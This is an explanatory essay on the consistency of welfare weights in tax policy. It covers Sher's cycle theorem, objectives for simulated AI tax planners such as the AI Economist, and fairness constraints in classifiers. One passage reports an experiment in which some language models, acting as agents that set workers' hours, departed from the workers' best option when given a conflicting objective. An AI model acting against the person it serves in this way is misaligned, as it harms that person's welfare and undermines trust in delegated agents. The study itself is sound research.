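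In the East, the marginal rate is b and residents earn 1 − b. Each resident also pays a lump sum of (1 − b)²/2, which is exactly large enough to keep their utility at 0. The total tax on an East resident is therefore

b(1 − b) + (1 − b)²/2 = (1 − b²)/2

In the Interior, the marginal rate is √(1 − b²), and a lump sum again keeps utility at 0. By the same calculation, an Interior resident pays b²/2 in total. A West resident pays 1/4 whatever they earn. The East and Interior payments add up to 1/2, so revenue is 1/4 per person at every value of b.

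As b rises from 0 to 1, an East resident's tax falls from 1/2 to 0, but nobody's utility changes. The rise in b does affect whether East residents pay more or less tax than West residents, and therefore how desirable a transfer between them is. The table shows four policies, two of which add a transfer of 0.1 from each East resident to each West resident.

| Policy | b | Transfer | Tax in East, Interior, West | Utility in East, Interior, West |
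|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None | 0, 0.50, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.15 | −0.10, 0, 0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.60, 0, 0.15 | −0.10, 0, 0.35 |
| D | 0 | None | 0.50, 0, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25 |

B is better than A, because West residents pay more tax than East residents throughout the transfer and so have larger weights. C is as good as B, because nobody's utility changes at any point in the move from B to C. The move from C to D reverses the transfer, and D is better than C because East residents now pay more tax than West residents. The move from D back to A is neutral, so A is as good as D.

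If each person's weight is 1 plus the tax they pay, the first improvement is worth 0.015 for each pair of East and West residents, and the second 0.035. The round trip therefore counts as a gain of 0.05 per pair, although it ends with the same taxes and utilities it began with.

Tax rates of 0% and 100% make the numbers simple, but less extreme rates also produce a cycle. If b moves between 0.6 and 0.8, an East resident pays 0.32 at one end and 0.18 at the other, while a West resident pays 0.25. A transfer of 0.03 is then bad at one end and good at the other. Sher's later version drops the West and makes the transfer between the two remaining groups. It gives total revenue as 1/2, but its own calculations yield 1/4. This error does not affect the argument.

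The cycle depends on people being able to change how much they earn. With fixed incomes, any change in someone's tax makes them better or worse off by the same amount, so libertarian weights are consistent. For weights of 1 + t, where t is the tax a person pays, the matching welfare function is minus the sum of t + t²/2 over everyone. Sher remarks that the case for these weights is not utilitarian, since it concerns the unfairness of taxing people heavily. But when incomes are fixed, giving priority to people who pay a lot of tax has the same effect as giving priority to people who have lost utility.

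### Which weights avoid cycles

In the three regions, an East resident's weight falls from 1.5 to 1 while their utility stays at 0. This cannot happen in a system of weights that Sher calls *structurally utilitarian*, where a person's weight changes only if their utility changes. This version of the definition assumes that utility depends on consumption minus the cost of effort, as in the example, so a lump-sum payment doesn't affect how much people work.

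Structurally utilitarian weights always come from a welfare function. To construct it, one adds up a person's weight as their utility rises from zero. If the weight is 3 while utility is below 5 and 1 above that, the person contributes 12 at a utility of 4, and 15 + 1 = 16 at a utility of 6. Doing this for everyone and adding the results gives a function of the form

W = Σ Fᵢ(Uᵢ)

where each Fᵢ rises with the person's utility and may differ from one person to the next. Sher's first theorem is that weights are structurally utilitarian if and only if they come from a function of this form. Since each Fᵢ is increasing, the function satisfies strong Pareto.

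This leaves some room for ideas of fairness. The weights can depend on anything about a person that taxes cannot change, so a planner could consistently give more weight to people who grew up in poor families. The weights cannot depend on tax paid, or on income or consumption alone.

The failure of poverty weights is less obvious, because poor people do seem to be worse off. Suppose the poverty line is a consumption level of 0.8. A person who earns 0.6 and consumes 0.68 has a utility of 0.68 − 0.18 = 0.5, where 0.18 is the cost of effort. If they earn and consume 1, their utility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They have crossed the poverty line by working harder and are no better off, but their weight has dropped. Sher proves that a smoothed version of these weights, with a small positive weight above the line, also produces a cycle. A planner could avoid the problem by basing the line on consumption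 minus the cost of effort, but that isn't what most people mean by poverty.

Sher's main theorem shows that whenever weights are not structurally utilitarian, there are four tax policies, all raising the same revenue, that form a cycle like the one from A to D. When the government can tax everyone individually, the proof follows the three-region example. One group, like the East, has its taxes rearranged so that its weight changes but its utility doesn't. A second group, like the West, is on the other side of the transfer. A third group, like the Interior, has its taxes adjusted to keep revenue constant without affecting its utility.

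Real governments mostly apply one tax schedule to everyone, and rearranging taxes under a single schedule always makes some people better off and others worse off. For this case, Sher replaces the steps to which everyone is indifferent with steps whose gains and losses cancel out according to the weights. The proof assumes that people differ in a single hidden trait, their ability to earn, and that more able people earn more.

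The theorem damages the proposal because it covers the weights that made the proposal new. Structurally utilitarian weights are consistent, but economists could already get them from a welfare function. Weights based on tax paid or poverty, two of Saez and Stantcheva's own examples, lead to cycles. However, Sher proves the theorem only for utility that depends on consumption minus effort cost, and notes that the condition for consistency changes under other assumptions. Equality-of-opportunity weights also fall outside the formal model because they depend on the whole distribution of income. The theorem therefore doesn't show that all the new weights are inconsistent.

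### From a cycle to a unanimity reversal

A cycle that returns everyone to where they started does no harm by itself, but a small change to it can leave everyone worse off. The following example is not in Sher's paper. Ann and Ben each start with a utility of 10. Ann's weight is 1 and Ben's is 2 when some feature of society is off, and the weights swap when it is on. The feature does not affect anyone's utility. It could be which of the two pays more tax, as in the three regions.

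| Step | Change in utility | Weights | Weighted change | Utilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reform | (−3, +2) | (1, 2) | +1 | (7, 12) |
| Feature switched on | (0, 0) | (1, 2) to (2, 1) | 0 | (7, 12) |
| Second reform | (+2, −3) | (2, 1) | +1 | (9, 9) |
| Feature switched off | (0, 0) | (2, 1) to (1, 2) | 0 | (9, 9) |

Each step counts as an improvement or as neutral, yet both people end up with 1 less unit of utility. Together, the four judgements imply that (9, 9) is better than (10, 10), which is a unanimity reversal. If the planner repeats the loop ten times, both utilities fall to 0.

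The same weights rank (9, 9) as worse if the planner compares the two outcomes directly, with the feature off throughout, because the weighted change is then −1 − 2 = −3. Pareto along paths guarantees this ranking, since both people lose at every point of the direct route. It does not rule out the opposite ranking, because each of the two reforms makes one person better off. The ranking therefore depends on the route, and a planner who considers reforms one at a time may never compare the final outcome with the starting one.

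Refusing neutral steps would not help. Suppose each switch of the feature also gives both people 0.1, perhaps because the new rules are slightly simpler. All four steps then count as strict improvements, and both people still end up 0.8 worse off.

The three regions can produce the same result if transfers are costly. Suppose the government starts from policy A and takes 0.05 from each East resident, but a tenth of this goes on administration, so each West resident receives only 0.045. It then lowers b to 0, takes 0.05 back from each West resident, gives 0.045 to each East resident, and raises b to 1 again. Both transfers count as improvements under weights of 1 + t, even with the administrative cost. East and West residents each end up paying 0.005 more than under policy A, and Interior residents pay the same, so policy A dominates the final policy. If the first transfer also required a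 fee of 0.001 from each Interior resident, it would still count as an improvement, and everyone would end up worse off.

### Are weights needed only at the current policy?

Saez and Stantcheva never claimed to rank all tax systems, and they state that their approach has no social objective for the government to maximise. A supporter could therefore reply that a government needs weights only for its current tax system, and that comparisons around a loop are irrelevant.

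This reply works for a single small reform, because one that makes everyone worse off never counts as an improvement under positive weights. In the example of Ann and Ben, the first reform alone leads to (7, 12), which neither outcome dominates.

The difficulty, as Sher points out, is that if the current tax system is not optimal, the government has to look for one that is, and it needs weights for the other systems it considers too. The proposal is also meant to explain why one person gets a larger weight than another. Once a planner has decided that weights rise with tax paid, that rule fixes everyone's weight under every tax system, and we can fairly ask whether the resulting judgements are consistent.

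A planner who kept today's weights for all later reforms would avoid the loop. With weights fixed at (1, 2), the second reform scores 2 − 6 = −4, and the planner rejects it. But the weights multiply gains in dollars, so if Ben's weight is always twice Ann's, taking another dollar from Ann and giving it to Ben always counts as an improvement, however rich Ben has become. Fixed weights also defeat the purpose of the proposal, since a libertarian wants Ben's weight to fall as his tax bill falls.

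According to Sher, making only modest reforms to the current system doesn't avoid cycles either, because the cycles can be as small as one likes. In the example with three regions, East and West residents pay the same tax when b is about 0.71, and any change in b that crosses this value allows a cycle.

Small cycles produce small errors, though. With weights of 1 + t, the false gain from a round trip is the size of the transfer times the change in an East resident's tax. For the cycle from A to D this is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and for rates between 60% and 80% with a transfer of 0.03 it is about 0.004. Halving both the transfer and the change in tax divides the false gain by four, while halving an ordinary reform only halves its gain. A government that makes a few small changes to a badly designed tax system can therefore mostly trust the weights. They are least reliable near an optimum, where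 the true gains are also close to zero, and over a long series of reforms, where the errors can add up.

Using the weights to describe what people think raises a further problem. Saez and Stantcheva's appendix reports a survey that asked people about the weights they would give to others. Sher imagines a respondent who thinks that heavily taxed families deserve more relief and who also has a consistent ranking of tax systems. Libertarian weights cannot describe this person correctly, because the weights lead to a cycle and the person's ranking does not, so the two must differ on at least one pair of tax systems. Sher concedes that many people have no consistent ranking of tax systems, but a method for representing people's values should not work only for those who are inconsistent.

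One could still reject the idea that tax policy should maximise anything. Sher allows that a government might instead follow principles about what it may and may not do. Generalised weights don't fit that approach, because a government using them looks for the best available reform at each point. That search makes sense only if "best" means the same thing from one point to the next.

### Returning to a welfare function

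The economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet criticised the proposal before Sher did. In a 2018 survey of research on fair income taxation, which Sher quotes, they argued that only a welfare function can produce social preferences that are both transitive and Paretian. Weights on tax changes can therefore meet both requirements only if they can be derived from a welfare function. A footnote in the survey adds that the argument strictly holds only for rankings that a function can represent.

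Sher's result goes further than Fleurbaey and Maniquet, who made the point in passing and assumed that the ranking had to be Paretian. Sher identifies which weights are consistent and shows that weights outside the structurally utilitarian class conflict with every welfare function, including those that violate the Pareto principle.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet's own solution is to bring fairness in earlier, when the planner chooses how to measure each person's well-being. The planner has to make this choice because preferences alone supply no common unit of utility. The planner then applies an ordinary welfare function to these measures, which keeps the ranking consistent and Paretian. Structural utilitarianism permits something close to this, since each Fᵢ can reflect moral judgements about a person's fixed characteristics.

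They accept that some principles, including libertarian ones, do not fit this framework. Sher thinks that libertarian weights misrepresent libertarianism in any case. Someone who regards taxation as similar to theft objects to the taking itself, and does not merely want the victims to have priority when the government next hands out money. Sher suggests a function that measures how bad it is to violate people's entitlements:

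W = −Σ sᵢ(Tᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the badness of taxing person i by Tᵢ, and the government maximises W while raising the revenue it needs. Suppose the badness is the square of the tax. Counting one resident from each region, policy D scores −(0.25 + 0 + 0.0625) = −0.3125. If b is about 0.71 instead, everyone pays 0.25 and the score is −0.1875. The function ranks the second policy higher, although every person is indifferent between the two.

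This function cannot produce a cycle, because it assigns each tax system a single number. But it violates Pareto indifference, and no system of positive generalised weights can reproduce it, since the two policies are equally good under any such system. Sher accepts the violation and is willing to call a policy an improvement if it makes everyone slightly worse off but is much fairer. Kaplow and Shavell, whose theorem describes the same conflict, conclude instead that only welfare should count.

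### When an AI agent decides how much someone earns

All the approaches so far assume that people choose their own incomes, and choose them well. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, examine what happens when an AI agent makes the choice. The agent could be a personal assistant that recommends working hours, or a gig-work platform that decides which shifts a driver sees first. Zhang, Xu and Chen cite generalised weights as one way to broaden the ethical criteria a tax planner can use, but the problem they identify can arise whatever the weights are.

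Suppose identical workers have an effort cost of z²/2, where z is income, and an agent always makes them earn 0.3 more than they would choose. At a tax rate of 10%, they would choose an income of 0.9, so the agent sets it at 1.2. The government then raises the rate to 11% and returns the extra revenue to the workers in equal payments. Each worker would owe 0.012 more tax on their old income, but their income falls by 0.01, so the government collects and returns only about 0.011 more per worker. On the standard test, each worker's net tax bill therefore rises by about 0.001, and the reform is undesirable under any positive weights.

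In fact every worker gains. The last unit of income takes effort worth 1.2 to a worker and brings in only 0.9 after tax, so earning 0.01 less is worth about 0.003. After subtracting the 0.001, each worker is about 0.002 better off. The test has rejected a reform that everyone would prefer. The mistake comes from the envelope theorem, not from changing weights or a cycle. The theorem holds only if people are already earning the amount that is best for them.

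Zhang and colleagues define the execution wedge as the gap between a worker's benefit from the last unit of income and the burden of earning it. The wedge is −0.3 in this example. They add a term for it to the standard optimal tax formula. A higher marginal rate has an extra benefit where agents make people work too much, and does extra harm where agents make them work too little.

A tax authority cannot find the wedge in its income records. Suppose a second group of workers has a lower effort cost and would freely choose to earn 1.2 at a tax rate of 10% and 1.19 at 11%. Their records match the first group's, but the reform makes each of them 0.001 worse off. Zhang and colleagues prove that such pairs of economies exist more generally, even when the weights on everyone's gains and losses are the same in both. They call income of this kind welfare-opaque.

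They also tested how language models make such choices in 4,500 runs with five models. Each run offered a set of options that listed weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet need, fatigue and an overall score. When told to serve the worker faithfully, the models always picked the highest-scoring option. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly picked that option, GLM mostly moved downward from it, GPT-mini mostly moved upward, and Qwen moved substantially in both directions. The workers were invented and the models could see the scores, so the experiment does not measure the wedge for real workers. It does suggest that the sign of the wedge could depend on which model a platform uses.

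A tax authority may not need to know the exact size of the wedge. In the example, raising the rate from 10% to 11% helps the workers if the wedge is below −0.1 and harms them if it is above. Audits of the agents, or surveys of how much people want to work, could be enough to tell whether the wedge is above or below −0.1.

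## Simulated tax planners whose weights depend on income

A planner that puts weights on changes can go wrong over a series of reforms, as in the cycles described earlier. A planner that instead multiplies people's whole utilities by weights that depend on income can go wrong in a single comparison. The best-known planner of this kind is the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce and Harvard built to design income taxes by trial and error in a simulated economy.

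### How the AI Economist works

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, put four simulated workers on a small map, where they gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house pays between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Each worker has the utility function

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins the worker holds after taxes, L is all the labour they have done so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value.

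The workers are neural networks that learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever raised their utility. Less skilled workers learned to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build. The planner, another neural network, sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every tax period, and the workers share the revenue equally at the end. The planner and the workers learn at the same time, so the workers keep adapting to the taxes. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax bills.

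Zheng and colleagues trained this planner to maximise equality times productivity. It scored 16% higher than a planner using Saez's tax formula, the best of the alternatives. Compared with no taxes at all, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

They also used a second measure, the sum of utilities weighted by inverse income, in an experiment where people played a simplified version of the game for real money. One of the AI-designed tax schedules did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and better than every alternative on the weighted sum. But a higher weighted sum is not clear evidence that the players were better off, because it can rise when a rich player becomes worse off.

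A year later, in a second paper titled *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) also used the weighted sum for training, with separate planners trained on it and on equality times productivity. With four workers, the planners beat Saez's formula by 8% on the weighted sum and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the margins were 2% and 8.6%. The ranking of the other tax systems depended on the objective. Saez's formula always beat a version of the US federal schedule on the weighted sum, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the rankings depend on the objective.

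### How the planner calculates its weights

The weighted sum is

S = Σ wᵢuᵢ, with wᵢ = (1/Cᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/Cⱼ)

The 2020 paper introduces the weights as 1/C, but in the evaluation it divides them by their total so that they sum to one. It calculates the weights from the coins each person holds at the end of the game, so every outcome has its own weights. The 2021 paper uses the same normalised weights and recalculates them at every step. Its main text describes them as inverse pre-tax income, but its formula uses the coins a worker holds.

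The weights multiply levels of utility, not changes in utility. The planner's reward at each step is the change in S since the previous step, but each value of S uses the utilities and weights at that step. Over a whole game the rewards add up to the final value of S, apart from a small discount on later steps.

Saez's formula uses weights on changes, and Zheng and colleagues set those weights to one over income. They note in a footnote that this doesn't match their own measure, because these weights treat each coin as adding the same utility at any income. The human experiment therefore judged Saez's formula by a somewhat different objective from the one used to set its tax rates.

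### When everyone gains and the score falls

The tests in this section are not in the papers. We assume everyone's utility is the square root of their income and leave out labour for now.

| Incomes | Utilities | Normalised weights | Normalised score | Score with plain 1/income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (1, 2) | (0.80, 0.20) | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| (1.01, 100) | (1.005, 10) | (0.99, 0.01) | 1.09 | 1.10 |
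| (4, 9) | (2, 3) | (0.69, 0.31) | 2.31 | 0.83 |

Both people are better off in the second row than in the first, yet the normalised score falls from 1.20 to 1.09, which is a unanimity reversal. The second person's utility rises fivefold, but their weight falls to a twentieth of what it was. Nearly all the weight moves to the first person, whose utility is still only about 1.

The move from (1, 4) to (4, 9) raises the normalised score but lowers the unnormalised one. Without normalisation, each person contributes √C/C, or 1/√C, which falls as income rises, so any gain to anyone lowers the total score.

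Normalisation confines the problem to people who are well above the average. Differentiating S shows that a small rise in someone's income lowers the score exactly when

uᵢ − S > Cᵢ · u′(Cᵢ)

where u′ is the extra utility from one more coin. The left side measures how far the person is above the weighted average, and the right side is what they would gain from doubling their income if extra coins did not lose value. With square-root utility and a poorer person at 1, the score rises until the richer person's income reaches about 5.8 and falls after that.

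With η at 0.23, the 2021 paper's value, the AI Economist's own utility function is less curved, so the threshold is higher. If two workers do the same amount of labour, the score starts to fall when one has about 11 times as many coins as the other. For one rich worker and three equally poor ones, the ratio is about 8. The planner redistributes income, so it may keep most games below these ratios.

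When a game does exceed them, the planner can choose a tax that is bad for everyone. Suppose only the richest worker is in the top bracket, and the top rate is already high enough to raise the most revenue. A slightly higher rate leaves revenue almost unchanged and makes the richest worker poorer. If that worker is above the threshold, the score goes up, so the planner raises the rate. Revenue is now below its peak, so cutting the rate back would give everyone a larger share of revenue and let the richest worker keep more of their earnings, but it would lower the planner's score.

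### Equality times productivity

The other objective looks quite different from a weighted sum, but it turns out to be one. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index times N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and the Gini index measures inequality by the differences between every pair of people. Multiplying the two makes the total in the Gini index's denominator cancel:

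equality × productivity = Σ Cᵢ − (1/(N − 1)) · Σ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ|

where the last sum counts each pair once. Consider the k-th poorest worker. One more coin for them widens the gap with k − 1 poorer workers and narrows it with N − k richer ones, so their coins have a weight of

1 − [(k − 1) − (N − k)] / (N − 1) = 2(N − k) / (N − 1)

With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. If they hold 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins, the score is 66.7. It is still 66.7 if the richest has 1,000 coins, because the fall in equality exactly offsets the rise in productivity. With two workers, the score is twice the number of coins the poorer one holds.

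The weights depend on income only through workers' ranks. Two workers have the same number of coins at the point where they swap ranks, so the score doesn't jump. In terms of coins, the objective satisfies weak Pareto because the score always rises when everyone has more coins, but it violates strong Pareto because the richest worker's gains don't raise the score.

The objective does worse in terms of utility, because it leaves out the cost of work. Suppose identical workers again have an effort cost of z²/2, where z is income. Without taxes, each earns 1 and has a utility of 0.50. Now the government adds 20% to wages and pays for it with an equal lump-sum tax on everyone. Each worker earns 1.2, and the subsidy and the tax cancel out, leaving a utility of 1.2 − 0.72 = 0.48. Equality stays at 1 and productivity rises by 20%, so the policy scores higher on the objective even though it makes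 every worker worse off.

The AI Economist can't introduce this subsidy, since its tax rates run from 0% to 100%. An ordinary tax can produce the same fault when one worker's effort reduces what others earn, as it may when they compete for the same wood. For example, each worker in a large group might earn their effort e minus 0.3 times the average effort, and lose e²/2 in utility from working. Without a tax, everyone chooses an effort of 1, earns 0.70 and has a utility of 0.20. With a 30% tax whose revenue is shared equally, everyone chooses 0.7, earns 0.49 and has a utility of 0.245. The tax makes every worker better off, but the planner would choose no tax because total income is higher without it.

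### Two later simulators

*ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) simulates households, firms, a central bank and a government. The government's reward is a weighted sum of household utilities, and each household's weight falls as its savings m rise. In the experiment, the weight is 1.2 − m for households with positive savings, with a minimum of 0.001, and 1.2 − 2m for households in debt, with a maximum of 3.2. The simulator recalculates the weights every quarter and doesn't normalise them.

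Each quarter's weights depend on savings at the start of that quarter, so they stay fixed while the quarter's utilities are added up. The problem arises over longer periods, because a household that saves more now has a lower weight in later quarters. If a household buys one unit of goods per quarter from a single firm, does no work and keeps its savings at 0.2, its utility is about 2.0 per quarter and its weight is 1, so it contributes 2.0 to the government's reward. If it instead keeps its savings at 1, its utility is about 3.0 but its weight is 0.2, so it contributes only 0.6. If every household made this change in savings, they would all be better off, but the government's reward would fall by 70%.

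In the experiment, the government learned to give larger tax credits to the poorer of two households, as Dwarakanath and colleagues intended. But many objectives that respect unanimous preferences would also favour the poorer household, so the result doesn't justify these particular weights.

Dizaji (2024), in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, used both of the AI Economist's objectives unchanged. He added voting over how to invest tax revenue, and let workers build houses together if they learned to use the same words for materials. He did twelve runs, one for each combination of two experiments, three systems of government and the two objectives. In the "Full-Utilitarian" system, the planner decides on investment without a vote; the name does not refer to a utilitarian objective. Dizaji found that workers came to share a language fastest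 under this system, but he calls the results tentative. His main results also pool the runs for the two objectives, so they don't show whether the choice of objective made a difference.

### Two repairs for the weights

The simplest solution is to fix the weights before comparing outcomes. If the weights stay at (0.8, 0.2), the three rows of the table score 1.20, 2.80 and 2.20, and both changes that make everyone better off raise the score. *Bailouts and Redistribution* (2025) uses fixed weights in a conventional economic model, where a planner maximises λ times one group's utility plus 1 − λ times the workers' utility.

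In a simulation, the weights could depend on each worker's skill, which doesn't change during a game. The planner cannot observe skill, but the simulator can use it to calculate the planner's reward. A real government would have to find some other fixed characteristic. It could not update the weights from last year's incomes, because the policy would then affect the weights again. With fixed weights, a worker who started poor would keep a large weight after becoming rich, as in the tax case.

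The second repair avoids this drawback by adding up an increasing concave function of each person's utility, meaning one that rises ever more slowly, like the square root. Another such function follows from the inverse-income weights themselves. With square-root utility, income is u², so a weight of 1/income on a small gain in utility is 1/u². Adding up these weighted gains as utility rises gives

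W = −Σ 1/uᵢ

This scores the three rows of the table at −1.50, −1.10 and −0.83, which are the unnormalised scores with the sign reversed. So the same weights rank every pair of outcomes the wrong way round when they multiply levels instead of changes.

The function has to apply to utility after the cost of work, because weights based on income alone can produce cycles. Workers in the AI Economist can have negative utility, for instance if they work hard early in a game but earn little. Logarithms and square roots are undefined for negative utility, but −e^(−u/k), with a positive constant k, is defined for any utility. A smaller k gives more priority to the worse off.

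Equality times productivity needs a different change. The planner could calculate it from utilities instead of coins, which would account for the burden of work. In the two examples above, the score would then fall with the wage subsidy and rise with the 30% tax. Dropping the factor N/(N − 1) from the definition of equality would also give the richest worker a weight of 1/N, so the score would count everyone's gains.

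### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Language models have since taken over some of these roles. In the simulation that Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, describe, up to 100 workers are copies of a language model with invented biographies, and their skills follow US census data. A language model also acts as the planner and proposes tax rates after seeing how earlier ones scored. It maximises

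Σ uᵢ/zᵢ

where zᵢ is the worker's pre-tax income. The formula doesn't normalise the weights, so it has the more serious of the two faults in the table. Take identical workers again, with a cost of z²/2 and a tax rate of b that the government returns in equal shares. They each earn 1 − b, and their utility divided by income is (1 + b)/2. Raising the tax from 0% to 50% lowers everyone's utility from 0.50 to 0.375 and raises the score per worker from 0.50 to 0.75. (This leaves out a constant in Karten and colleagues' utility function that is negligible at ordinary incomes in dollars.)

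This may have had little effect in the experiments. The share of workers in each pre-tax income bracket stayed stable over 6,000 steps, which suggests that the weights didn't change much either. With stable weights, the planner is close to maximising a fixed weighted sum. In one version, the workers also vote each year on whether to replace the planner, so they can reject taxes they all dislike if the challenger offers something better.

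Other recent work on tax planners still uses equality times productivity as a measure. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months and judged it by equality times average wealth. The model did better in the long run than Saez's formula, the US federal schedule and no taxes. The measure doesn't subtract anything for work, so it can't show whether the households would have preferred the result. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) uses equality times productivity as its indicator of social welfare in a tax task with four workers, even though effort lowers the workers' utility.

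In *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), the government maximises production × (1 − Gini index), without scaling the index by N/(N − 1). The richest household therefore has a weight of 1/N if production equals the total of the quantity the index measures. But if the index measures wealth and production is a year's output, a gain in the richest household's wealth lowers the score. The objective also leaves out the households' dislike of work.

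None of these four uses either repair, although both would take little work. Zheng and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can optimise any objective the designer chooses, so switching to a concave function of utility would need only a different reward and a new training run. ABIDES-Economist already offers equal fixed weights as an option.

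## Fairness and rights added to a welfare objective

The simulated planners promote equality through their weights. Designers of systems that decide who gets a loan, a job or a college place more often add fairness as a separate requirement, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates. Such a requirement can reduce approvals for both groups.

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off and must use the same cut-off for groups A and B. The numbers are invented.

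| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points | −40 |
| 600 | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 100 |
| 700 | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 60 |

Without a limit on the gap, the lender chooses a cut-off of 600. If a regulator limits the gap to 15 points, the lender moves to 700, because a cut-off of 500 would lose money. Applicants who score between 600 and 700 no longer get loans, nobody gains one, and profit falls. If the stakeholders are the two groups and the lender, all three prefer 600, so a regulator who ranks 700 higher because its gap is smaller produces a unanimity reversal.

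This assumes that a loan is good for whoever gets it. If most applicants between 600 and 700 would default and end up worse off, the stricter rule could help them.

### Stricter parity in a trained classifier

Hu and Chen (2020), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, find the same conflict in a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates approvals from refusals with a straight boundary. Training penalises applicants who fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The fairness constraint limits how strongly an applicant's score can vary with group membership, and a smaller tolerance ε makes the limit stricter. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members the classifier approves.

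Their method follows every applicant as ε changes and finds the breakpoints at which someone's status changes. Between breakpoints, a stricter constraint leaves every decision the same and only makes the classifier fit its training data less well. That counts as a loss to the lender, so the looser setting dominates. At some breakpoints, an approved applicant also loses approval while nobody gains it. Finding all the breakpoints takes about as much computing as training a single support vector machine.

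Hu and Chen tested the method on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated a positive prediction as a benefit, as when a lender uses the model to grant credit. The constraint affected the result only when ε was below about 0.175. Tightening it tended to raise the share of women with positive predictions and lower the share of men, but neither share moved steadily in one direction. At some values of ε, tightening the constraint left both groups worse off. Hu and Chen suggest that someone who puts welfare before parity may therefore prefer an ε of about 0.045 to one of about 0.015.

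The size of these effects is uncertain because the procedure counts everyone who falls short of the machine's safety margin as misclassified, even those on the right side of the boundary. If the margin is 1, for example, a creditworthy applicant who scores 0.4 gets the loan but counts as refused. A fall in both groups' approval rates also doesn't mean that every applicant is worse off, since a few may gain approval while more lose it. The general finding holds despite both problems. The lender's cut-offs show that a decision-maker who always prefers the smaller gap will sometimes choose a dominated option.

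### Reading welfare weights off a classifier

The earlier version of the paper, Hu and Chen (2019), also translates a classifier's decisions into welfare weights. It imagines a planner with a fixed supply of some good who maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. At the best division, a little more of the good must add the same amount to the total whoever receives it. If mᵢ is how much person i would gain from a little more, then

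wᵢ = k / mᵢ

where k is the same for everyone. Someone who would gain a lot from more of the good, but does not get it, must have a small weight.

The formula is less informative for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender has one loan to give, three applicants would gain 4, 2 and 1 from it, and the lender gives it to the third. The formula yields weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. With these weights, a loan to any of the three adds 4/7 to the weighted total, so the lender's choice only ties with the alternatives. For it to be the single best choice, the third applicant's weight must be more than 4/7.

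Hu and Chen prove that suitable weights exist for any classifier, even though they also find that some classifiers are dominated. Both results can hold because the planner can only distribute as much as the classifier does. In the lending example, a planner matching a cut-off of 700 has only enough loans for the people above 700, so nobody else can get one unless one of them goes without. The comparison leaves out the loans that the stricter rule eliminated. Welfare weights can therefore show whom a classifier favours, but not whether it wastes opportunities to help everyone.

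### Causal definitions of fairness

Limits on approval gaps don't account for why the groups differ. Other definitions of fairness depend on what would have happened if the decision, or the person's race, had been different. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines five of these definitions in the case of college admissions.

| Definition | What it requires |
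|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal rates among applicants who are alike in whether they would graduate if admitted and if rejected, and in any other chosen traits |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, an equal share in each group who would have graduated if admitted |
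| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission if the applicant's race, and everything that race affects, had been different |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, but only for effects of race that run through chosen causes, such as access to test preparation |

Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that everyone who might run admissions values an applicant at

u = chance of graduating if admitted + λ · (1 if the applicant is in the target group, 0 otherwise)

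The college wants to admit more students from the target group. Decision-makers may disagree about λ, the value of diversity, but none makes it negative. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, members of the target group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues set λ to 1/4 and, for each definition of fairness, computed the best policy that met it. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the target group.

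This result holds beyond the simulation. An undominated policy has to use a cut-off within each group, because otherwise it rejects a stronger applicant in favour of a weaker one from the same group. Swapping the two would raise the expected number of graduates without changing diversity, so every decision-maker would approve.

But cut-offs rarely satisfy the fairness definitions. Under counterfactual equalised odds, the college can choose its two cut-offs so that both groups have the same admission rate among would-be graduates, say 80%. The number of places fixes that rate, so the college has nothing left to adjust. The definition also requires equal admission rates among would-be dropouts, which the same cut-offs would produce only by coincidence. If they admit 30% of would-be dropouts in one group and 20% in the other, the policy fails. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost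 every population, in a precise mathematical sense, each policy that meets the definition has an alternative that dominates it. The result also covers conditional principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. Predictive parity is weaker, and an undominated policy can satisfy it, though not in the simulation.

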